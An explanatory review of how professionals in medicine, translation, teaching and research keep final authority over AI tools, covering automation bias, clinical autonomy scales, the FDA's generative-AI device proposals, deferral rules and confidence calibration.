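# Keeping AI tools subordinate to human judgement in translation, diagnosis, teaching and research

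## What it means for a tool to advise and a person to decide

Many professionals now begin their work with the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A translator revises a machine draft, a radiologist opens a scan on which software has marked a suspected clot, a teacher reviews a proposed grade, and a scientist reads an analysis that a program planned and ran. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, names healthcare, research and education among the fields where such systems already do useful work. Usually, the tool advises and the professional decides. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) quotes the World Health Organization's version of this principle for medicine: "the final decision should remain with humans".

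Decision support software informs or advises a professional, who then decides and may be free to ignore it. Having a human in the loop is stricter, because a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect, as when a publisher prints no machine translation until a reviser has passed it. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, reports that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to let a designated person oversee, question and override their output. It also complains that "human in the loop" has become a comforting phrase. The complaint has some merit, because the phrase describes a step in a procedure without indicating how good the review is.

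### Formal and effective authority

Final authority is the power to settle what happens in a case, such as which diagnosis the hospital acts on or which grade the student gets. Whoever is authorised to decide under the rules has formal authority, but effective authority belongs to whoever's view actually determines the outcome.

A doctor might sign every report that a diagnostic tool drafts without changing any of them. The hospital's rules give her formal authority, and a patient with a complaint would look for her name on the report. Her signatures alone are not enough to tell whether she also has effective authority, because she may have studied each scan and agreed with the tool each time, or read only the last line of each draft.

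Economists met this split inside firms long before AI raised it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority, and they trace the gap to information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate. She holds back when he knows much more than she does and their aims are close enough. In their model she discovers the best option for herself with probability *E*, and he discovers his with probability *e*. If she has found hers she takes it, and it is worth *B* to her. If she has not, she accepts his proposal, which is worth on average α*B*, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected return is

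*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to inform herself. The middle term is the rubber stamp. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* the subordinate settles the matter, though the rules give him no right to.

The same model can be applied with the doctor as the superior and the tool as the subordinate. A longer list of scans leaves the doctor less time to look carefully at each one, so *E* falls. A better tool raises *e* towards 1. Effective authority passes to the tool's output, even though the rules stay the same. The fit is imperfect, since software has no career to advance, and α would have to stand for how good the tool's answer is by the standard the doctor would have applied had she looked. But the model does show that rubber-stamping need not be laziness, because a superior who overrules without knowing anything about the case will probably pick something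 worse. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the causes, and both are common in hospitals.

If a doctor never changes the tool's output, a long enough record is strong evidence that she is letting errors through. Suppose the tool errs in 2% of cases, independently from one case to the next, and she signs 400 reports without changing any. About eight of them should contain an error, and the chance that none does is roughly 3 in 10,000. A low rate of changes doesn't show the same thing. The World Economic Forum article cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists departed from the tool in only about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten when they did.

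Between those extremes, the evidence is hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs as a hospital system introduced a detection tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or slid into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The data fit both explanations. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. Radiologists who moved the cursor over only 8% of the alerts agreed with the tool's positive findings 81% of the time, as did those who moved it over 45%. The authors suggest that the less attentive group was bypassing the tool while the more attentive group was vetting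 it. If so, the two groups gave the tool quite different degrees of authority even though they agreed with it equally often.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, say approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate a recommendation. Otherwise, they write, the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. Even a doctor who can do all of this may be too tired to do it. They also point out that whoever controls which hypotheses or alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape the decision well before the moment of approval, without having the right to make it. A worker quoted in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of staff in three fields of work, described this effect: "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point."

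Calling the tool the decision-maker in such cases is shorthand, because somebody wrote the rule that the score settles the loan. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that machine outputs acquire authority through an organisation's rules, and that the system does not hold authority as a person in a post does. Tools can also shift authority from one person to another. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to firms where the output goes to a supervisor instead of the worker who does the task, so the person who decides may not be the one who knows the case.

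### Over-reliance, under-reliance and override

An override is a professional's decision to depart from the tool's output. Its value depends on whether the professional or the tool was right. Over-reliance means accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* describes radiologists who could use or ignore a fracture-detection tool. Their readings differed from the tool's in 144 of 1,143 cases. The tool caught 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, because they relied on it too little or perhaps never opened it. The radiologists found 37 fractures that the tool missed and raised fewer false alarms. Across all cases, the tool alone was correct in 94.1%, and the radiologists with the tool available were correct in 93.4%.

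Those figures show no over-reliance on the tool, which should worry a reader. The tool was wrong in 68 cases and the radiologists in 76, which add up to the 144 disagreements, so the study recorded no case in which both were wrong. Either the radiologists never accepted one of the tool's errors, or the study's method of establishing the correct answer could not detect it when they did. Shared mistakes are harder to notice than disagreements because agreement looks like confirmation.

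### When a decision is high-stakes

In much professional work, mistakes do little harm. A reviser can fix a clumsy sentence in a draft translation in a few seconds. A decision becomes high-stakes when the harm is hard to reverse, when the affected person cannot check the work, and when the professional owes that person reasons.

Gitau's case has all of these features. Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer, and its diagnosis depends partly on the share of plasma cells in a bone marrow sample. The count can decide whether a patient starts a demanding course of chemotherapy, and the patient cannot recount the cells. An asylum seeker whose testimony reaches a judge through a translation is in much the same position, as is a student whose exam grade keeps them out of a university course. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes confining AI to a supporting role in high-risk operations and requiring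 that human choices truly shape the outcome, which means people must have effective authority over it.

The duty to give reasons is easy to overlook because a correct decision seems to satisfy everyone. In *From Tool to Agent*, the healthcare systems suggested diagnoses, while clinicians made the decisions and remained responsible for them. The finance systems made the decisions themselves, and staff had to explain to customers decisions they had not made. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that debates about oversight focus too much on the professional's judgement and too little on the person affected, who needs room to understand and question the decision. Human approval does little for that person if whoever gave it cannot explain the decision.

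### How errors come to light

A check on a tool is only as good as the means of finding its mistakes, and here the four professions differ sharply.

A diagnosis can sometimes be tested against later events, such as whether the patient recovers or whether a surgeon finds a tumour, but this evidence is patchy. In the lung-clot study, the tool processed the first scans of 35,896 patients, and only 3.8% of them had another scan within 30 days. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot despite the tool's negative reading, there was agreement in 54% of the follow-up scans that no clot was present. Either the clot had never existed or treatment had dissolved it. Some diagnoses also depend on convention. Experienced specialists disagree about what counts as a plasma cell, and Gitau argues that neither side need be wrong, since each applies a slightly different version of a standard that the profession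 has never fully written down. If a tool scores 94% against such labels, the score measures how often it agrees with a particular group of experts.

The person who needs a translation is often the person least able to check it. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a test of the automatic scores that developers use to rate translations, gives an example in which one added negation produces "The drug did not improve symptoms". The sentence is fluent and plausible, but it states the opposite of the original. Someone who reads both languages would catch that error. Finer judgements are less reliable because evaluators differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency, as *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes. Professional translations are also an imperfect standard. At WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, annotators found at least one error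 in 19% to 87% of the segments of the human reference translations, depending on the language pair.

Grades have no independent true value. If a teacher adds up marks wrongly or misses a correct answer in arithmetic, anyone can show the mistake. But if two examiners give the same essay 58 and 66, no further fact can settle which is right, and a third examiner can only add another opinion. An appeal can establish that a marker ignored the criteria or treated two students differently, but otherwise it replaces one judgement with another. A grading tool that closely matches teachers' grades therefore reproduces their habits, including any bad ones.

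Of the four fields, research offers the strongest tests, but only for some of its products. Another team can re-run a computation or repeat an experiment, and a mathematician or a computer program can check a proof line by line. But Zheng and colleagues report from recent evaluations that a run that looks successful can hide weak use of evidence or code that no longer follows the plan. The choice of what to study is harder to test, as grading is. Zheng and colleagues cite work in which AI and experts agreed more about established breakthroughs than about which open questions were promising.

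### What the tools can do in late 2026

On several of these tasks, the tools now match or beat the people who use them. In translation, Kim and colleagues reviewed the WMT results and found that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

The medical results are more striking. Microsoft researchers built a tool that works through a case step by step, as a doctor does, and it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the comparison took place in a controlled simulation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes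 a test on messier material, emergency-department records, in which a model also outperformed two experienced physicians using only the information they had at the time. In primary care, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) scored plans for diagnostic tests out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Opus averaged 90.3 against 66.9 for physicians. The physicians' plans were rated poor or very poor in 20.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the model's.

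Zheng and colleagues note that research systems now connect generating ideas, running experiments, analysing results and drafting papers. Teaching has no comparable ranking for grades because there is no true grade to score against.

While tools were plainly worse than professionals, giving a person the final say looked like an obvious safeguard. When a tool is often right, that safeguard needs to be tested. Overrides improve accuracy only if the professional is right in more than half of the disagreements. In the 32,000-scan study, the radiologists were right in well over half. In the fracture study they were right in 68 of 144, just under half, and for some tasks researchers now claim that the AI does better alone. Accuracy alone doesn't determine who should decide, because a patient or a student may also be owed reasons and somebody who answers for the result.

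Whether a tool advises and a person decides depends on several conditions. Someone has to set the tool's autonomy level, meaning how far it may act without a person approving each case. The tool's stated confidence has to match its accuracy, and doubtful cases have to reach a person. That person needs the time, evidence and standing to disagree with the tool, and enough skill without it to know when they should. When a decision goes wrong, responsibility has to fall clearly on the professional, the company that built the tool, or the deployer, meaning the hospital, school or publisher that put it to use. The public also needs some control over where institutions use these tools.

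## Deciding which decisions a tool may make

Before a tool is used, somebody has to decide how far it may act. If a doctor had to decide for each patient whether to let the software handle the case, she would lose much of the time it was meant to save. Hospitals already divide authority among their staff in advance. For example, a nurse may give a certain painkiller without approval for each dose because a doctor has approved a standing order. Permissions for software can work the same way if the hospital can state exactly what they cover.

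### Five levels of autonomy in medicine

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale for clinical AI. Each level applies to a particular task and action within a workflow, so one product can sit at several levels. The level depends mainly on who has authority to carry out the action and whether a person must authorise it in each case. The table applies the scale to an imaginary tool that helps manage a patient's dose of a blood-thinning drug.

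| Level | Name | What the tool might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the patient's recent clotting results on a chart |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a lower dose, leaving the doctor to write any new prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the new prescription and holds it until the doctor approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose within set limits, with no approval for that patient |
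| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the treatment for months and revises the plan as the patient's condition changes |

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, nothing happens unless the doctor turns the advice into an order. At A2, the order already exists, and they require her authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case before the system releases it. This step makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. With an A1 tool, she writes a prescription whether or not she agrees, but with an A2 tool she can agree with one click and has to write a new order if she disagrees. Effective authority can therefore shift towards the tool even though the doctor keeps all of her formal authority.

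The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. At A3, the tool acts without anyone authorising the individual case, so people have approved the rule it follows but not its action for each patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly distinguishes drafting a set of orders for a clinician from placing an order autonomously. It recommends human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions, when it can still change the outcome, instead of a nominal review at the end.

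Other schemes put their main dividing line in the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5 and treats L3 as the critical move from advice to delegated action. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law with three classes of system in Utah, which has already let an AI system renew prescriptions. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system follows a protocol approved in advance and acts before a provider has looked at the case. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats and prescribes with no meaningful review, which the draft defines as a provider's assessment of the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Without that definition, a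 company could call almost any approval button a review.

The five-level scale has a weakness in that it sorts tools by formal authority. Liu and Liu also record how strongly a tool influences the decision, but only as a description that doesn't determine the tool's level. An A1 tool whose advice a tired doctor always follows therefore ranks below an A2 tool whose drafts a careful doctor often rewrites. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting several things separately, including what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who can override it. Such a profile leaves out less than a single label does, though it is harder to write into a regulation.

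Liu and Liu would attach two documents to each permission. An "automation scope of practice" records what the tool may do and under what conditions, and an "autonomy safety case" sets out the evidence from that deployment and the remaining risks. If the conditions are no longer met, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. For example, the blood-thinner tool might drop from A3 to A2 after the laboratory changes its equipment, until staff confirm that the readings still mean the same thing. Liu and Liu don't treat a higher level as progress, and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. They say independent researchers still have to test whether different assessors would assign a tool the same level.

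### The FDA's two axes

One A3 tool might reschedule appointments, while another might start treatment for a stroke. Both have the same level of autonomy, but the second could do far more harm. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, published a discussion paper that treats autonomy and possible harm separately. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* concerns devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The FDA is asking for feedback on the paper, which is not guidance, and leaves open whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas.

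One axis describes what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four steps as non-directive information, information that directs action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis describes the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the agency, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

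A manufacturer cannot make a device less directive just by softening its language. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should" or adds "talk to your doctor". A conversation can also drift from general information into instructions, so the FDA would assess realistic exchanges of several turns. Tools for patients may need tighter controls because, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes, patients often lack the knowledge to recognise an error.

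Lenz compares the axes to standard device risk assessment, which considers the probability and severity of harm. As a tool becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This assumes the overseer catches some errors. If a clinician approves every output, the supervised version is no safer than the autonomous one.

### Testing a device as if it were a doctor

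The FDA is considering testing how reliable devices are with methods modelled on medical training and licensing. Examiners cannot test a trainee doctor on every possible patient, so they sample her knowledge and judgement and then watch her practise. Testers have the same problem with a device that accepts open-ended questions, because they cannot try every question.

In the first of two stages Innolitics describes, testers would run the finished device through large sets of cases outside the clinic, choosing what to test from ten elements according to the device's use and risk. Some elements cover clinical work, such as calculating a dose for a patient with poor kidney function or asking the right follow-up question. Others cover conduct, so a device fails on safety if it presents contested information with false confidence, and one that takes actions should stop for a human check before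 an irreversible step. Testers would also look for missed emergencies and needless alarms, since sending patients to hospital unnecessarily also does harm.

The second stage checks performance in clinical conditions. The FDA lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Researchers run the device on past patients' data.
2. A hospital runs it in the background and records its outputs, but keeps them out of patients' care.
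3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Researchers follow its use in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the last of these. Where a question has no single correct answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician in practice". The choice matters because a device could beat the median clinician and still fall well short of the panel.

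The analogy with licensing has limits. Examiners can test only a sample of tasks because a doctor who passes a difficult examination can usually handle the simpler tasks they left out. Software may have a less predictable mix of strengths. It can also change after the examination if the supplier updates the underlying model, so the FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect such changes and whether they should repeat the tests.

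### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A central dispute is over the competency tests. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but objects to broad claims of "competency". It wants tests of the specific tasks that a device will perform and a record of where the device is and isn't reliable. This fits Liu and Liu's practice of assigning levels task by task. But nobody can list every task for a device that answers whatever a patient types, which is why the FDA turned to sampling.

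Commenters and lawyers also want to know how a device's position on the grid would affect its regulation. The Chamber wants the position to guide risk management and evidence, but not to automatically determine the device's regulatory route. It warns that if a small change in description brings much heavier duties, companies will design devices to avoid those duties rather than to address the risk. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and opposes any presumption that a tool is riskier just because patients use it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has yet to say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to its three existing device classes.

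People also disagree about timing. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favours the exchange, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. That is true of some failures, but they would harm patients before anyone noticed. Lenz observes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

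The American Medical Association called for oversight of AI tools in proportion to their risk. Provider groups want developers to be accountable for the tools' safety and performance, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes legal experts' doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Earlier, the industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new regulatory pathways, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

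### A rule for passing cases to a person

Even with a tested tool and an agreed level of risk, a hospital must still choose which cases the tool may settle alone. Deferral means passing a case from the tool to a person under a set rule. A simple rule depends on the chance *p* that the tool is right, the chance *h* that the person would be right, the cost *r* of the person's review, and the loss *L* from an error.

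If the tool acts alone, errors cost (1 − *p*)*L* per case on average. If the person decides, the hospital pays *r* for the review and errors cost (1 − *h*)*L*. The tool should therefore act alone only if

(1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *r* + (1 − *h*)*L*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *h* − *r*/*L*.

Suppose the person is right 95% of the time and a review takes time worth 10, in the same units as the harm. If an error does 1,000 units of harm, the threshold is 0.95 − 10/1,000, or 0.94. If an error does only 50, the threshold falls to 0.95 − 10/50, or 0.75. At that lower threshold, the average loss is 12.5 per case whether the tool or the person decides. The tool makes more mistakes, but the extra harm equals the value of the person's time.

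As *L* grows, the threshold rises towards *h* but never exceeds it. If the tool is more accurate than the person on a given case, the rule therefore favours the tool, however serious an error would be. High stakes alone don't justify giving the decision to a person, so the justification has to come from outside the formula, for instance from the duty to give reasons.

In the FDA's proposals, the tests would provide evidence about *p*, the comparison with clinicians would provide evidence about *h*, and the consequences axis gives a rough ranking of *L*. But an average for the whole device is a poor substitute for an estimate for the individual case. In the fracture study described earlier, the tool alone was slightly more accurate than the radiologists who had it available. Applying the rule to those averages would remove the radiologists at any value of *L*, and the fractures that only they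 found would be missed. A better rule would identify the cases in which the radiologists were likely to be right.

### Where the rule breaks down

The first difficulty is estimating *p*. Suppose a tool reports a 96% chance of being right on a group of cases but is right on only 88%. With *L* at 1,000 and the other figures as before, letting it act costs 120 per case, while review would cost 60. With *L* at 50, the same mistake doesn't change the decision, because 88% is still well above the threshold of 75%. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, matters most when an error in the estimate would put a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

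The person's accuracy can also be lower on the cases that the tool defers, since some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for everyone. If *h* is 0.95 overall but 0.80 on deferred cases, the correct threshold at *L* = 1,000 is 0.79. A hospital that still uses 0.94 will send the person cases on which the tool is right 85% of the time. Each of those reviews has an expected cost of 210, against 150 if the tool had acted. The person's accuracy can also be higher on deferred cases, because some cases that are hard for software are easy for people. The hospital can find out which is true only by recording how people perform on deferred cases.

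People often disagree about how bad an error is. Missing a cancer and alarming a healthy patient are different harms, so a serious version of the rule needs at least two values of *L*. The hospital also pays for the review, while the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. If the hospital sets *L* at 50 and the patient would set it at 1,000, the hospital will accept a tool that is right 75% of the time, while the patient would demand 94%. Using a formula makes this choice visible but doesn't determine whose value to use.

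Some harms may also be too severe or uncertain to average. Liu and Liu (2026) discuss AI that controls physical equipment, such as a machine that repositions a patient, in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*. They argue that the machine must be competent, but that what it is allowed to do should also depend on whether people can recover from a credible failure. Staff must be able to detect the failure, interrupt the action, and reverse or treat the harm, and the possible damage must have a limit. If the machine fails this test, they would restrict it, redesign it or refuse permission. Under the simple rule, a high enough *p* could outweigh all these concerns.

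### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold relies on the tool's confidence and an assumption about how well the person performs. Research on learning to defer instead trains a system to choose whether the tool or the person should decide each case, using past cases for which it has both the correct answer and the person's answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel set out the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). During training, the system is penalised for the tool's errors on cases it keeps and for the person's errors on cases it passes on. The tool can therefore be weak on cases that people handle well. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), developed a way to train the predictor and the deferral rule together.

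*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learned when to use an existing AI model's reading and when to use the clinicians'. On UK breast-screening data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two readers examine each scan and an arbitrator settles disagreements. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66% without missing a larger share of cancers. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These tests used past cases, so they don't show how clinicians would behave once the system was deciding which cases they read.

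Clinicians might well behave differently. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) gave people wildlife conservation images that an AI system had deferred. People judged the images more accurately when they knew that the system had deferred but could not see its prediction. So *h* depends partly on what the screen shows, and a value from old records may no longer hold if the interface changes.

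If the tool settles all the easy cases, the hospital also stops collecting data on how people would have handled them, so it cannot tell when the division of work needs changing. One remedy is to send a random sample of those cases to people as well, though this takes some of their time.

A hospital can also write down which decisions a tool may make. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting AI decide alone on cases that meet set criteria and support clinicians on the others. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* similarly recommends explicit thresholds for which actions run automatically, which need confirmation and which go to a clinician. Its automatic tasks are modest, such as monitoring laboratory values and identifying missing tests. A learned rule may divide the cases more accurately,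 but a clinician or regulator can read a written rule and object to it before it affects anybody.

### The scale in translation, teaching and research

A hospital that translates discharge instructions for patients could use software at any level from A0 to A4. At A0 the software supplies approved medical terms, and at A1 it suggests wording for a sentence. At A2 it prepares the full translation and holds it for a reviser, while at A3 it sends certain standard instructions without review. At A4 it might maintain all the hospital's translations and update them when the originals change. The boundary between A1 and A2 is weak in translation because a suggested sentence can become the finished sentence without further work, whereas in medicine a recommendation is distinct from a prescription. A patient who uses a translation app at home has no reviser, so a scale based on a professional's permission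 is of little use for describing that case.

In teaching, a tool for marking essays might display the marking criteria at A0 and propose a grade at A1. At A2 it would enter the grade for the teacher to release, and at A3 it would release grades for low-stakes exercises itself. At A4 it might run a student's assessment over a whole term, choosing later tasks based on earlier work. These levels are easy to assign, but the deferral rule is harder to apply. Because an essay has no independent true grade, *p* can only measure agreement with some group of markers. The harm from a wrong grade is also hard to estimate, since a two-mark error may not matter in a practice essay but could decide a university place in a final examination.

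In clinical research, screening patients for a drug trial is a closer match. Software could extract relevant facts from medical records at A0, judge whether a patient qualifies at A1, and prepare an enrolment for the investigator's approval at A2. An A3 version would exclude patients who failed fixed criteria, and an A4 version would revise its search as recruitment progressed. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* combines autonomy with impact on the trial, much as the FDA combines its two axes. It generally recommends against fully autonomous action on critical tasks, and it recommends the strictest controls for uses that approach autonomy over eligibility, safety or regulatory documents.

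The scale can still understate the tool's power in this task. If an A1 tool gives the investigator a list of promising patients, she can reject anyone on it, but she may never see the patients the tool left out. The tool has then made the final decision about them, without any action that counts on the scale. A hospital that wants the investigator to decide must also have her check some of the records the tool passed over.

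## Showing how sure the system is

The deferral rule requires an estimate of the chance that the tool is right about the case at hand. A professional checking the tool's work needs the same estimate to know where to look hardest. The software can indicate this chance by attaching a percentage or a word like "probably" to its answer, offering several possible answers, or withholding an answer. These signals help only if they reflect how often the tool is right.

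### Calibration

Suppose a diagnostic tool gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, and 780 of them are right. A calibrated tool would have got about 900 right, so this one is overconfident by 12 percentage points. A doctor who trusted the 90% figure would expect about 100 wrong diagnoses but get 220.

Most tools report many levels of confidence, so testers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's confidence with its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

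ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |confₘ − accₘ|.

*N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, and confₘ and accₘ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. In the example, every answer falls in one bin, so the ECE is |0.90 − 0.78|, or 0.12. If the same tool also gave 1,000 answers at 60% confidence and got 570 right, the gap in that bin would be 0.03 and the overall ECE would fall to 0.075. The lower ECE makes the tool look better, but its 90% answers, which a busy doctor is most likely to accept without checking, are as unreliable as before. A hospital should ask for the gap in each bin as well as the average.

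A tool can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. One that is right in 78% of cases and reports 78% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the doctor no idea which cases to check. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme example, in which a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

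Testers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, the AUC, is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance and 1 if it separates the answers perfectly. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough past cases, a hospital can relabel the tool's "90%" as "78%". Relabelling can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the answers in the same order.

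### Confidence in words and numbers

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes by computing a probability for each possible next fragment of text. On a multiple-choice question, developers can read off the probability of each option and treat it as the model's confidence. For a free answer, they can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". Users normally see only the text, which may include a percentage that the model generated in the same way as the other words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that such written estimates are less accurate than the probabilities developers can read off.

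Unprompted expressions of doubt are a weak signal too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was a reason to check, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2% of unhedged ones. Overall, hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). A reviser who checked only the sentences that a model seemed unsure of would miss most of its mistakes.

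How much doubt a model expresses also depends on how the user frames the question. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each containing a correlation too weak to establish a cause. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models declined to infer a cause in 92% to 100% of their responses. When asked for practical advice on the same data, they declined in only 7% to 18%. One follow-up sentence asking the model to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases.

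The scenarios concerned business, but the pattern should also worry people in other professions, because a doctor or a head teacher usually wants to know what to do. The follow-up sentence at least takes little effort, and a deployer could build it into the tool instead of relying on each user to remember it.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times. If a model gives four different birthdays for the same person, at least three are wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice, then compared its answers. The system gave the first answer if the two were consistent and abstained otherwise.

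The scores imply that GPT-5's share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, while its share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and correct answers from 71% to 61%. Both models lost some correct answers, but the drop in wrong answers was much larger, which is a good trade in a profession where errors do serious harm.

But answers that agree can still be wrong, because a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it every time.

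### Average accuracy and consistent accuracy

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tests whether models that usually get an easy question right do so every time. Its 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, form 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On a stricter measure, a model passed a group only if it answered each of the four variants correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

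Some drop is inevitable, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each answer would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and got 97.5% of the questions right four times out of four. Nearly all its failures were on questions that it failed repeatedly. Asking it the same question twice would expose those failures only if its wrong answers differed. Across all 18 models, repeated failures accounted for roughly half of the shortfall, and answers that varied from run to run for the rest.

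Success on similar questions was also little reassurance. Among the top 12 models, in most of the groups with any failure, just one of the four variants caused trouble. A second company's model is not necessarily an independent check either. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused hardly any trouble.

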